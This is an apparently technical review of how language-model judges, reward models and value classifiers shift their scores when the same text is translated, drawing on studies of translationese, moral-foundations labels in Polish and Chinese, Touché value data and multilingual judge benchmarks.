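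Kunz and colleagues tested whether 16 small language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, assign higher probability to translationese than to natural Swedish. They used 600 film subtitles, each with a machine translation and a human alternative. When given only the Swedish, the models assigned the human version a higher probability in 46% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. When given the English sentence first, they did so in 32% to 49%. A value scorer given the original alongside the translation might also penalize literal wording less, which is another reason to score the two versions separately. But the study measured sentence probabilities, and a scorer need not give higher value scores to more probable text.

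The most direct evidence on language-model judges comes from *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The team machine-translated reference answers into another language and back, then asked judges to choose between the result and the original. Each judge saw the two answers in both orders, and only consistent choices counted. The full published figures are for a version of the test in which the team also added small errors to the machine text. On one dataset, an unmodified Qwen3 judge chose the machine text in 9% of cases for languages with plenty of training data, 11% for those with a moderate amount and 27% for those with little. The highest figure was 47%, for Yoruba.

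Even in Yoruba the judge chose the original slightly more often, so these figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' description of judges as systematically favouring machine-translated text. The added errors also complicate the comparison, because a judge with weak Yoruba may miss them. The rise from 9% to 27% shows that the judge becomes less reliable in languages with less data, but a preference for translationese may explain only part of the rise.

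Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell human text from machine-translated text 82% of the time, using the internal representations of an ordinary fine-tuned judge. This result is more worrying for anyone using small classifiers to score whole corpora. A value classifier that works from similar embeddings would have the same information, and might use it if translated pages in its training data happened to score higher or lower. Using several translation systems may not expose the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues trained their improved judge on text from seven different systems in turn, its remaining bias varied only between 0.14 and 0.18, so the systems may leave similar traces.

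Yin asked four judges to compare a good English answer with its own Chinese translation. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and when they chose, all four picked the Chinese version more often. Because the Chinese version was always the translation, this could be a mild preference for Chinese or for translated text. Repeating the test with answers first written in Chinese would help to tell which. Despite the high tie rates, 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts changed when Yin put whole comparisons between a better and a worse answer into Chinese or a mix of the two languages. All four judges were also most accurate in English, a pattern that random noise alone would not produce.

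These judges were choosing the better answer, and natural wording is a legitimate reason to prefer one. Style is less relevant to a rubric question about cruelty, so the effect on value scores could be smaller, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Untranslated pages are an imperfect baseline for this measurement. Kunz and colleagues note that much of the web text used to train models is translated, especially in languages with little data. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found traces of translationese even in text that models write directly in other languages. A Korean page with no English original may therefore still read like a translation. The developer could measure the degree of translationese in each page, as *Translationese-index* (2025) does by comparing a text's probability under two language models, and then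 check whether drift remains among pages with similar index values.

### The language of the rubric

If a developer translates the rubric along with the document, both the text and the scoring instructions change. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave language-model judges professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages, with instructions in the language of the text. A difference between Hindi and English scores could therefore come from the Hindi answers, the Hindi rubric or both. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, which had no rubric, and their scores differed by language too, so the rubric can't be the whole explanation.

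To separate the two factors, the developer scores every pair under both rubrics. The average scores, again invented, might be:

| | English rubric | Korean rubric |
|---|---|---|
| English document | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Korean document | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Changing the document from English to Korean adds 0.2 points under the English rubric and 0.4 under the Korean one. The extra 0.2 is an interaction between the document's language and the rubric's. Perhaps the Korean word for "respect" in the rubric draws the scorer's attention to polite verb forms, which only the Korean document has. Changing both the document and the rubric adds 0.5 points, but a study that compared only the all-English and all-Korean versions could not separate the effects of the document, the rubric and their interaction.

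The design needs no extra document translations, but it doubles the number of scores. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 could take about 1,000 pairs instead of 500 if a page's drift under one rubric is uncorrelated with its drift under the other. The Korean rubric is also a translation, so the developer should try more than one version of it. The scorer should explain its scores in the same language throughout, or the language of explanation becomes a third factor. A developer who plans to use only an English rubric needs just the first column.

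### Where pairs come from

People choose texts to translate for reasons such as needing the law in both languages, selling a product abroad or spreading a religious teaching. Few people would pay to translate a stranger's personal post, such as one about hiding his mother's car keys.

| Source | Usual translator | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary and UN texts | Professionals | Slang, crude insults, most private life |
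| Translated news | Journalists and agencies | Most personal writing, and details that editors cut for local readers |
| Parallel web corpora | Often unknown | Pages nobody translated, and free translations that matching software misses |
| Machine-translated web pages | A language model or translation system | Whatever the machine fails to carry over |

Parliamentary and UN texts have the most dependable translations, but their language is usually formal, so a scorer could show no drift on them and still drift on forum posts. News covers a wider range of subjects, though its neutral tone may bunch value scores near the middle. Parallel web corpora, which software builds by finding pages that appear to be translations of each other, seem closer to ordinary web text. But many contain matched sentences rather than whole documents, and it is often unclear which text is the original or whether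 the other was machine-translated.

Machine translation is the only one of these sources that can start from a random sample of the web. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* translated pages from other languages into English, partly to keep the variety of what people write in those languages. It also used a prompt meant to preserve the original formatting, style and even mistakes. Checking the translations is harder, because standard translation metrics can't handle such long texts. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) had three language models rate 500 translations of educational web pages from English into Spanish for meaning, fluency and completeness. The main faults were overly literal technical terms and small omissions. A small omission could matter more for values than for facts if it removes the closing line in which a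 writer condemns what came before.

A reasonable compromise is to machine-translate several hundred ordinary pages in each direction and pay professionals to translate some of the same pages. If the standard deviation is 0.8, as before, the developer could detect a mean shift of about 0.22 with 100 professional translations. A sample of that size would reveal a serious problem with the machine translations but not a subtle one.

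### Four hard cases

Some texts have no translation that holds everything fixed. An invented example is "My brother lies in bed till noon and to my mother till dinner." Korean uses different verbs for lying down and telling lies, so a translator can keep both facts and lose the joke, or write a new joke and change the facts. The first version may read as a plain accusation, and a scorer might give the page a different honesty score. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of AI translations of memes, says that common translation metrics were not designed to find a few decisive passages in a long, fluent text. It also cites evidence that language-model judges may penalise creative solutions. If one failed pun changes a page's score by a full point, the mean of 500 pairs changes by only 0.002, so the developer will find it by checking the largest individual differences, not the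 average.

Proverbs are more of a problem because they often state a value outright. A literal Korean translation of "Spare the rod and spoil the child" might seem to be about saving a stick. A Korean proverb, "Raise a precious child with the rod", gives similar advice but adds the word "precious", which might raise the care score. The developer can score both Korean versions to see how much the result depends on the translator's choice. Automatic quality checks may wrongly favor the literal version. Marmonier and colleagues tested 21 systems that rate translations on English idioms in nine languages, and most rated literal versions higher than idiomatic ones. Only three consistently preferred the idiomatic versions.

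Prayers are difficult to translate for this test because an accepted translation already exists. English versions of the Lord's Prayer ask God to forgive "trespasses" or "debts", while the usual Korean version asks forgiveness for sins. A model trained on thousands of copies of the prayer may reproduce the standard text instead of translating the given one. A round trip would then return flawless English and could not be used to check the Korean. The scorer may also recognise the prayer and respond more to what it has learned about Christianity than to the words. The developer could compare the standard text with a fresh translation in plain modern Korean, and bilingual raters could judge whether the two express the same values.

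Honorifics are the clearest problem for the design, because the translator of the page about the ageing parent has to choose how deferential the son is to his mother, which the English doesn't specify. Translating back into English removes any added deference, so the two English texts match. Quality metrics may not detect it either, since *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that they are poor at capturing differences in register. The developer can instead make two Korean versions, one deferential and one plain. If respect for authority scores 3 in English, 3 in plain Korean and 4 in deferential Korean (invented scores), the extra point comes from the verb forms. Many Korean readers may see those forms as ordinary good manners, with little bearing on whether parents should be obeyed, so the rubric has to specify whether they count.

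## Whether moral content survives machine translation

Honorifics and idioms show that translation can change the values in a text, but not how often it does. The most direct evidence comes from *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, in which Maciej Skórski of the University of Luxembourg had a language model translate nearly 52,000 English social media posts into Polish. His results support the title's conclusion in one sense, but they don't show whether a scorer would give the English and Polish versions the same score.

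### Moral foundations as labels

The posts already had labels based on moral foundations theory, the idea in psychology that people in every culture share five basic moral concerns. Human coders had read each English post and recorded which of the five concerns it expressed, if any.

| Foundation | What it concerns | Example post, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Compassion and preventing harm | Sorrow for children separated from their families at a border |
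| Fairness | Justice, rights and equal treatment | A call for equal access to healthcare |
| Loyalty | Solidarity with one's group | A call to support the troops |
| Authority | Respect for hierarchy, duty and tradition | Advice to respect one's elders |
| Sanctity | Purity and avoiding degradation | A defence of marriage as sacred |

Each foundation covers both a virtue and its opposite, so a post that demands obedience to the police and a post that mocks them can both be labeled authority. The labels record which values a text is about, not how much it supports them.

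### Four checks on the Polish posts

Skórski used 17,886 posts from Reddit and 33,858 from Twitter, on subjects from everyday moral dilemmas to a hurricane. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, translated them for about $200. It was instructed to keep each post's tone, including any slang, sarcasm or aggression.

Two checks used LaBSE, a multilingual model that gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. The similarity between a post and its translation averaged 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. Centered kernel alignment, which measures whether posts that resemble each other in English still do so in Polish, was 0.86 out of 1. But high similarity doesn't guarantee that a translation preserves values. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, the set of translations with the higher average similarity (0.79, against 0.71) produced the larger differences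 in models' moral judgements.

In another check, Claude Sonnet rated about 200 translations from each of ten collections of posts and found no problem in 94.6% of them. The same model had produced the translations, and it rated their tone, slang, formatting and names, but not their moral meaning.

In the most informative check, Skórski trained two simple classifiers for each foundation, one on the English posts and one on the Polish translations, and compared how well they identified posts labeled with that foundation. He measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen post with the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen post without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

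| Foundation | Reddit: AUROC in English | Reddit: loss in Polish | Twitter: AUROC in English | Twitter: loss in Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.016 | 0.837 | 0.019 |
| Care | 0.850 | 0.007 | 0.845 | 0.010 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.006 | 0.843 | 0.013 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.010 | 0.806 | 0.014 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.001 | 0.813 | 0.011 |

These losses are small. Even for authority on Twitter, the Polish classifier would rank only about 19 fewer pairs correctly in every 1,000.

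Some collections lost more, such as tweets about Hurricane Sandy, where the average loss across the five foundations was 0.031. These tweets also had the lowest embedding similarity, 0.84. Claude Sonnet still rated their translations 9.5 out of 10, tied for its highest rating, so its ratings were evidently a poor guide to how much moral information survived.

### What AUROC leaves out

Suppose a scorer rates six posts for respect for authority (all scores invented). The three with the authority label score 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0 in English, and the three without it score 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0. The labelled post scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a labelled and an unlabelled post, so AUROC is 0.89. If every post scores 0.6 points higher in Polish, the order stays the same and AUROC is still 0.89. But with a global cut-off of 3.0, two posts pass in English and three in Polish. Halving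 every Polish score wouldn't change AUROC either, so AUROC can stay the same when loadings or intercepts differ between languages.

Training a separate classifier for each language also hides such shifts. If translation made every post sound ruder, the Polish classifier would adjust its baseline to match during training. A developer who applies one scorer to both languages gets no such adjustment. Centered kernel alignment misses these shifts too, because it subtracts each language's average embedding before comparing the two sets.

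The Polish posts also kept the labels given to the English originals, and no Polish speaker relabelled them. The Polish AUROC therefore measures how well a translation predicts what readers saw in the original. A translation might lose its moral force for Polish readers but keep enough clues about its subject for a classifier to guess the label. It might even reverse the post's meaning and still match the label, since posts for and against obedience share one. For *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, by contrast, two native Chinese speakers reviewed a sample of translations in both directions and confirmed that they preserved the moral framing.

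Skórski's data would allow a test closer to a developer's problem. LaBSE handles both languages, so a classifier trained on the English posts could score both versions of every post, and the average difference would estimate score drift. The study is good evidence that enough moral information survives translation for a classifier to rank posts within Polish, as a per-language quota requires. A global cut-off also needs equal intercepts, and the evidence for those is weak because none of the four checks compares scores in this way.

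### What went wrong in the Polish

The translation instructions include an example that is coarser in Polish than in English. The writer of a sample tweet about #MeToo complains that powerful men think they "can get away with anything" and ends with "smh", short for "shaking my head". The model Polish translation ends with *no kurwa*, a strong obscenity, although the instructions list "smh" among the abbreviations to leave unchanged. It also changes "can get away with anything" to "can do what they want", which loses the suggestion that the men escape punishment. A value scorer might rate the Polish tweet higher for abusive language and lower for concern with justice.

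In the audit, 3.9% of the translations had minor problems, including softened tone, inconsistent slang and faulty formatting. Another 1.5% had errors such as bad grammar, reversed meanings, untranslated passages and refusals to translate. Refusals could matter even though they are rare, because a model is probably most likely to refuse to translate the hateful posts that a values filter is meant to catch.

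Posts in African American Vernacular English were especially hard to translate, and the model often had to paraphrase them. Many were in a collection of tweets from research on hate speech, which had the lowest kernel alignment, 0.81. For care, AUROC on this collection was close to chance in both languages, at 0.506 in English and 0.510 in Polish. A classifier that can't detect the moral content in English would score about the same even if translation removed that content, so the similar scores don't show that it survived.

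Skórski got a better result on these tweets by fine-tuning a language model instead of training a simple classifier. AUROC for fairness rose to about 0.68 in both languages, with a gap of 0.006. That is more reassuring, but it covers only one foundation. In tweets about All Lives Matter, another collection with much of this dialect, AUROC for authority fell by 0.047 after translation.

### Why authority lost more

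Skórski attributes the larger authority gap to culture, not to translation errors. He argues that Poles express authority differently, and cites research showing that norms about authority vary more between countries than other moral norms. But the posts were translated from English, and the labels come from readers of the English originals, so Polish norms could affect the result only through the translator's choices or the way LaBSE represents Polish.

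Translation loss is at least as plausible. Polish has polite and familiar forms of address where English has only "you", so the translator may have added or removed deference. LaBSE might also represent authority less clearly in Polish. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2023) found that broadly similar multilingual models can differ between languages in what they represent as moral.

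The gap also varies by subject. It was 0.047 for tweets about All Lives Matter but 0.003 for tweets about #MeToo, two thirds of which have the authority label. A general difference between Polish and American attitudes wouldn't predict this variation, although Skórski notes that norms about authority depend on the subject.

He suggests asking native speakers to relabel some of the Polish posts. Translating the posts back into English would also help. If a classifier trained on the back-translated posts performed as well as one trained on the original English, the information must have survived in the Polish, and LaBSE's handling of Polish would be the likely cause of the gap.

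### Chinese text with labels from Chinese readers

Labels from native readers make a stricter test. In *Beyond English*, Cheng and Hale (2025) compared several ways of finding moral foundations in Chinese text, mainly on about 1,500 sentences from Chinese news sites. Chinese annotators had labelled the sentences with official "core socialist values" such as patriotism and integrity, and five native speakers converted these labels into the five moral foundations.

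One method translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and classified them with Mformer, a model trained on English moral labels. Another counted words from a Chinese moral dictionary. A third applied Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, directly to the Chinese text, first with only a prompt and then after training on labelled English posts, either alone or together with their Chinese translations.

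Cheng and Hale reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a method's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds. Some methods left many sentences unlabelled, and the published accuracy figures count only the labelled ones. The last column is accuracy multiplied by the share of sentences labelled.

| Method | F1 | Sentences labelled | Correct, out of all sentences |
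|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.27 | 100% | 27% |
| Translation into English, then Mformer | 0.47 | 100% | 50% |
| Chinese dictionary | 0.43 | 64% | 29% |
| Llama, English prompt only | 0.53 | 80% | 43% |
| Llama, trained on English posts | 0.65 | 62% | 41% |
| Llama, trained on English posts and their translations | 0.74 | 72% | 54% |

Cheng and Hale conclude that translation is inadequate and that language models work much better. The F1 scores support this, but every test sentence expressed a moral foundation, so each one that Llama left unlabelled was a miss. Counting those misses reduces the best Llama model's lead over translation to about four percentage points. That model is more accurate than translation when it assigns a label, which could suit a developer who wants only confident labels.

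XLM-T, a smaller multilingual model, has an average F1 of 0.31 on sentences that have a given moral foundation, compared with 0.36 for translation. Its F1 of 0.63, which appears to beat translation, also counts sentences correctly identified as lacking the foundation.

The dictionary's poor result is less surprising, because a dictionary ignores each word's context. Such a dictionary also loses meaning when translated. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes translating the entries of an English moral dictionary into five languages and back. After back-translation, the entries' average similarity to the originals ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic.

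Mformer's low score for loyalty on the translated news sentences may be due less to translation than to the annotators and the models using different criteria for loyalty. Its F1 was 0.21, slightly worse than guessing at 0.23. This seems to be the clearest case of damage by translation, and Cheng and Hale blame a loss of cultural nuance. But Llama scored only 0.16 on the original Chinese with a Chinese prompt, and 0.50 with an English prompt. Mformer also reached 0.71 for loyalty on translated scenarios that Chinese speakers had written to illustrate the foundations. In the news sentences, the annotators tended to apply the loyalty label to sentences about government, which Llama classed as authority or fairness.

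Translation did cause some errors. Google Translate gave the literal meaning of a Chinese phrase for faking an accident to get compensation, which hid the dishonesty. It also turned an expression for favouring someone into "look towards". But Llama made cultural mistakes even without translation. Native speakers usually labelled examples of filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents, as authority, while Llama often labelled them only as care. A Chinese reader and a model could therefore label a page about looking after an ageing parent differently even if the translation were accurate.

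Cheng and Hale also ran a version of the test that the Polish study lacks. They trained a model on translated posts with inherited labels and compared its output with native readers' labels. In Chinese, training Llama on both the translated and the English posts raised its F1 from 0.53 to 0.74. In Italian, the same kind of training with an English prompt lowered its F1 from 0.46 to 0.27, and its F1 for loyalty from 0.57 to 0.04. The Italian test used only 492 short tweets about immigration. Llama labelled 75% of them before training and all of them afterwards, so the later scores probably include harder cases. Even so, inherited labels that work in one language may fail in another.

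### Nine languages in the Touché data

Touché, a series of research competitions on analysing arguments, offers similar material in more languages. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages, including Hebrew, Turkish and Greek. More than 70 scholars of human values labelled the texts in the original languages, using 19 values from Schwartz's theory. They also recorded whether each passage described a value as attained, as safer streets attain security, or constrained, as a rise in crime constrains it. The organisers supplied English machine translations of all the non-English texts.

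In French, 30% of sentences had at least one value label, compared with 31% in English and 86% in Hebrew. Each team labelled different texts, so the gap could come from the texts or from the labelling. Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, suspected that labelling styles differed, so similar sentences might get different labels.

The model that won the competition has a separate final stage for each language. This helps it reproduce the labels because it can learn each team's labeling habits. That could be a drawback for a developer who wants value scores to be comparable across languages, because if the Hebrew team labeled too generously, the Hebrew stage will reproduce that error.

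Systems that used the original texts took the first two places, with F1 scores of 39 and 35 out of 100, while no team that relied only on translations scored above 28. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation, because the teams used different models and the winners also gave theirs the two preceding sentences as context. The winners' entry for the translated texts beat every other team's, so a better system accounts for some of the difference. *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024* (Yunis, 2024) describes the second-placed system, which used the originals because of doubts about the translations' accuracy, but did not test whether those doubts were justified.

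*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) uses the English version of the data, a set of 74,000 sentences. About 86% of them are translations that keep the labels given to the original text, so a classifier trained on them may learn both translationese and the different teams' labelling habits.

A developer could also use this data to test score drift directly, by running one scorer on the roughly 64,000 non-English sentences and their translations and comparing the two sets of scores for each language. This test wouldn't use the human labels. The dataset is available on request for research on detecting human values. Because it consists of news and manifestos, the results would apply better to formal prose than to forum posts. Every translation is into English, so the test couldn't separate the effect of translation from the effect of language.

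## How far scores move when only the language changes

The studies of moral labels tested whether a classifier could still find moral content after translation, but not whether its scores rose or fell. Research on language-model judges and reward models comes closer to testing this, because several teams gave one scorer the same texts in many languages and compared the scores. These scorers rate answers for quality or safety, so the results are only indirect evidence about value scores.

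### Eight scorers and 23 languages

The most direct comparison of raw scores is *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, in which Zhou and colleagues tested four prompted judges and four reward models. Each scorer rated about 400 answers in 23 languages, 100 each from ordinary chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. The judges used a scale from 1 to 5. Reward models have no fixed scale, so the team standardised each model's scores before averaging them.

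| Language | Judges, all answers | Judges, safety | Reward models, all answers | Reward models, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 2.91 | 0.22 | −1.02 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 2.79 | 0.54 | −0.69 |
| Korean | 3.46 | 2.77 | 0.07 | −1.25 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 2.43 | 0.21 | −1.21 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | 2.59 | −0.38 | −2.03 |
| English | 3.25 | 2.59 | −0.54 | −2.15 |
| Italian | 3.20 | 2.48 | −0.07 | −1.54 |

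The judges' average scores were highest for Hindi and lowest for Italian, half a point apart. Without Hindi, the range is 0.31. Korean answers scored 0.21 points higher than the same answers in English. The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight scorers. Of the four judges, M-Prometheus, the only one trained specifically to evaluate several languages, had the widest range, from about 2.5 in Italian to 3.2 in Hindi.

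Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was −0.81. Indonesian was an exception. The benchmark classes it as having less training data than Hindi, but reward models scored it well below Hindi and as low as Chinese. Ukrainian was another exception on the safety answers, which are the closest to values. The judges put it near the bottom of the 23 languages and English near the middle.

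The scorers were more consistent about which languages were at the extremes than about the size of each shift. The correlation between language averages was 0.59 for two scorers built on the same Llama model, but close to zero for some other pairs. A developer therefore can't apply one scorer's correction for Korean to another scorer.

This comparison used only answers that the benchmark marks as the worse of two. Zhou and colleagues chose them because scores for good answers bunch near the top of the scale, which would hide differences. But if loadings vary between languages, the drift could be smaller or reversed for good answers.

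### How good the translations were

Zhou and colleagues describe their texts as professionally translated by humans. But Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *M-RewardBench*, report that they translated an English benchmark with Google Translate and had people check the results. They also removed items that did not translate well, such as requests for rhymes or for corrections to English grammar.

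Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish then read a sample and chose the better answer in each pair. Their choices matched the original English labels 80% to 87% of the time before the team refined the data, and 94% to 98% afterwards. This suggests that the refined translations usually preserved which answer was better, but a translation can do that and still make both answers politer or vaguer. Gureja and colleagues did not test human translations, but they found that reward models and judges were one to three percentage points more accurate with Google Translate than with a weaker translation system.

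Translation could therefore account for part of the drift. A translation that obscures a mistake or harmful suggestion might raise the answer's score. English, the only language with untranslated text, also received the lowest scores from reward models, which would happen if those models favoured translated wording. Such a preference can't be the whole explanation, because Greek and Chinese were both translated and their average reward scores differ by 0.92. Translation quality might vary between those two languages, and scoring professional translations of a few hundred of the same answers would show how much this matters.

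### Good rankings with unequal pass rates

Researchers usually validate such scorers by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the better answer the higher score. Shifting every score in one language by the same amount doesn't change this accuracy, because both answers in a pair are in the same language. Zhou and colleagues emphasise accuracies above 90%, but the individual scorers they tested averaged between 80% and 91%. Their argument doesn't depend on the higher figure. Even where accuracy exceeded 95%, the share of answers above a common threshold differed by up to 34 percentage points between languages.

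In this test, the threshold for each scorer and category was the median score, so about half of all answers passed. On the harder chat questions, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates was 43 percentage points for reward models. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA, picked the better safety answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, yet 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One question asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which accepted that premise, scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

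The gap looks large with a median threshold because many scores lie close to the median. Removing only the lowest-scoring 5% of pages would probably produce a smaller gap in percentage points, though the relative difference between languages could be greater.

The pattern also appeared in two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Depending on the judge and category, average scores differed between languages by 0.55 to 1.28 points, and pass rates by 14 to 33 percentage points. English was among the three lowest-scoring languages in every case. Zhou and colleagues call these frontier judges, but much stronger models were available by December 2026, and their scores may differ less between languages.

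### What an offset can't correct

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from every score in a language, which has the same effect as giving that language its own threshold. For each reward model and category, Zhou and colleagues calculated how far each language's average was from the overall average and subtracted the difference from that language's scores.

| Category | Gap in pass rates before | Gap after |
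|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Harder chat | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |

The correction shrank the gap by 60.9% on average. It also removed all the differences between language averages, as subtracting an average always does, though the paper presents this as a finding. The 60.9% figure may be too high, because each offset appears to have been calculated from the same answers it was then used to correct.

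It also used a separate offset for each category. English reward scores were 0.45 lower than Greek ones for reasoning, 0.77 lower for ordinary chat, 1.46 lower for safety and 1.62 lower for harder chat. A single offset for Greek would correct too much in some categories and too little in others. Web pages vary more than these answers, so a value scorer might need separate offsets for news, forum posts and advertisements.

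After the correction, scores were still more spread out in some languages than in others, with a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. The smaller spread in Persian could come from a lower loading or from less random error, and an offset doesn't change either of these.

The other difference was an interaction between language and text, meaning that some answers gained or lost more than the offset for their language predicted. This interaction made up 18.8% of the remaining variance on average, and between 10.8% and 25.3% for individual reward models. At 18.8%, the typical departure for one answer in one language is about 0.43 standard deviations, which is enough to change which answers pass even within a language. Some of these departures may come from errors in translating particular answers, so 18.8% is an upper limit on the reward models' average contribution.

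Offsets also require the developer to know which language a page is in, and software that detects languages can fail on mixed-language text.

### Whether uncertainty raises the score

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea that uncertainty about a language raises a reward model's scores. They measured uncertainty by how improbable an answer was according to the underlying language model, summing the negative log-likelihood of its tokens. Languages with higher totals tended to receive higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 when all four reward models were combined and 0.35 to 0.67 for individual models.

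This measure depends on length, and models split the same answer into more tokens in Hebrew than in English because Hebrew is less familiar to them. Under one model the total was 2.6 times higher in Hebrew, but the average per token was almost identical, at 33.97 and 33.52. The paper defends using the total by arguing that a per-token average cancels out the difficulty of a language. But with so little difference per token, the total is nearly proportional to the number of tokens, and a scorer that favours longer texts would produce the same correlation.

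Other measures avoid this problem. One reward model predicts five separate qualities of an answer, and those predictions differed more from one another in the languages it scored higher. Two judges gave more varied judgements when asked repeatedly about answers in those languages. Uncertainty therefore seems to be associated with higher scores, but these are correlations across 23 languages that also differ in script, grammar and amount of training data.

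A stronger test compares answers in the same language. If uncertainty raises scores, the more improbable answers should score higher than the others. They usually did for reasoning, but on the harder chat questions, one reward model scored improbable answers higher in all 23 languages and another scored them lower in all 23. Adding the language to a statistical model that already included uncertainty improved its predictions in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category. Uncertainty may contribute to the drift, but a developer couldn't use it to predict the drift for a new language.

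### Low agreement is a different problem

Other studies measure how often a scorer gives the same verdict in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models parallel answers from five tasks, which together covered 25 languages, and treated each language as a separate rater. The models marked each answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. The main result was an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

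kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among raters and can handle more than two. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Across all models and tasks, the published figures average about 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades, so agreement was even lower than the headline figure.

Kappa can be low even when disagreement is rare. All the answers Fu and Liu used were correct reference answers, and in one reading-comprehension task GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of them. Two raters who each accept 97.7% of answers at random would agree 95.4% of the time. The kappa for this task was only 0.14, but that implies agreement between languages on about 96% of answers. On summaries, GPT-4o accepted 66% of the answers and had a much higher kappa of 0.54, which implies agreement on only about 79%.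 Its kappa was higher despite more frequent disagreement because chance agreement is much lower when verdicts are mixed.

Kappa also can't distinguish a constant shift from inconsistent scoring. Suppose four texts score 2, 3, 3 and 4 in English. In one language they score 3, 4, 4 and 5, and in another 3, 2, 4 and 3. Neither language matches English on any text, so kappa is below zero for both. Subtracting one point from each score in the first language makes them all match English. The second language has the same average as English, so there is no overall shift to subtract, and the texts rank in a different order.

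A value scorer could have either problem or both. The mean and spread of drift in translated pairs measure the two separately, but kappa combines them, so it is more useful as a warning than as the basis for a correction.

As a remedy, Fu and Liu propose a majority vote among three open models. They compare the vote with the worst of the three, and its kappa is usually higher. But it had a higher kappa than the best of the three in only two of ten tests. Voting would also not remove any shift that the models share, such as the high scores for Hindi in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised agreement slightly, while a more detailed rubric made little difference or lowered it.

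### Safety judgements on translated answers

A study of safety judges shows why it helps to report raw agreement as well. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate 356 GPT-4o-mini answers into French, Arabic, Persian, Telugu and Hindi. Most of the answers gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, and 56 responded to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer. The team reported both the percentage of verdicts that matched across languages and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

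| Judge and question | Type of answer | Matching verdicts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5: does it explain its decision? | Advice and decisions | 98.7% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5: is it safe? | Advice and decisions | 80.0% | 0.58 |
| Command-A: is it safe? | Advice and decisions | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini: is it safe? | Advice and decisions | 100% | Undefined |
| Gemma 3 27B: is it culturally sensitive? | Violence and crime | 77.0% | 0.02 |

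On safety, Command-A's verdicts agreed across languages far more often than Claude Haiku's, but its alpha was much lower because it nearly always gave the same verdict. GPT-4o-mini always gave the same verdict, so there was no variation from which to calculate alpha. It was perfectly consistent across languages, but a filter that gives every page the same score is useless. Developers should therefore test invariance on documents that the scorer can tell apart in at least one language.

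Cultural sensitivity was the least consistent question overall. For advice, the most consistent questions were about things visible in the text, such as a warning or an explanation. Many value criteria are more like cultural sensitivity than the presence of a warning. Neither measure gives the direction of the changes, so these results don't show whether the judges were stricter in Telugu or in English.

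### The choice of judge and prompt

The size of the language effect also depends on how researchers set up the scorer. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected 1.07 million scores from four open models, using nine prompting strategies and texts in 27 languages. They calculated how much of the variance in scores was associated with each factor.

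| Factor | Share of variance, all tasks |
|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7% |
| Combination of judge and prompt | 5.6% |
| Language | 4.3% |
| Prompt | 1.2% |

The language figure reflects more than drift, because the languages had partly different datasets. In the machine translation task, language accounted for 32.5% of the variance in scores, but only 3.0% once the team excluded a dataset of computer translations whose actual quality varied between languages. The judges had been right to score some of those languages lower, so psychometricians would call most of that difference impact, meaning a real difference in quality, rather than bias.

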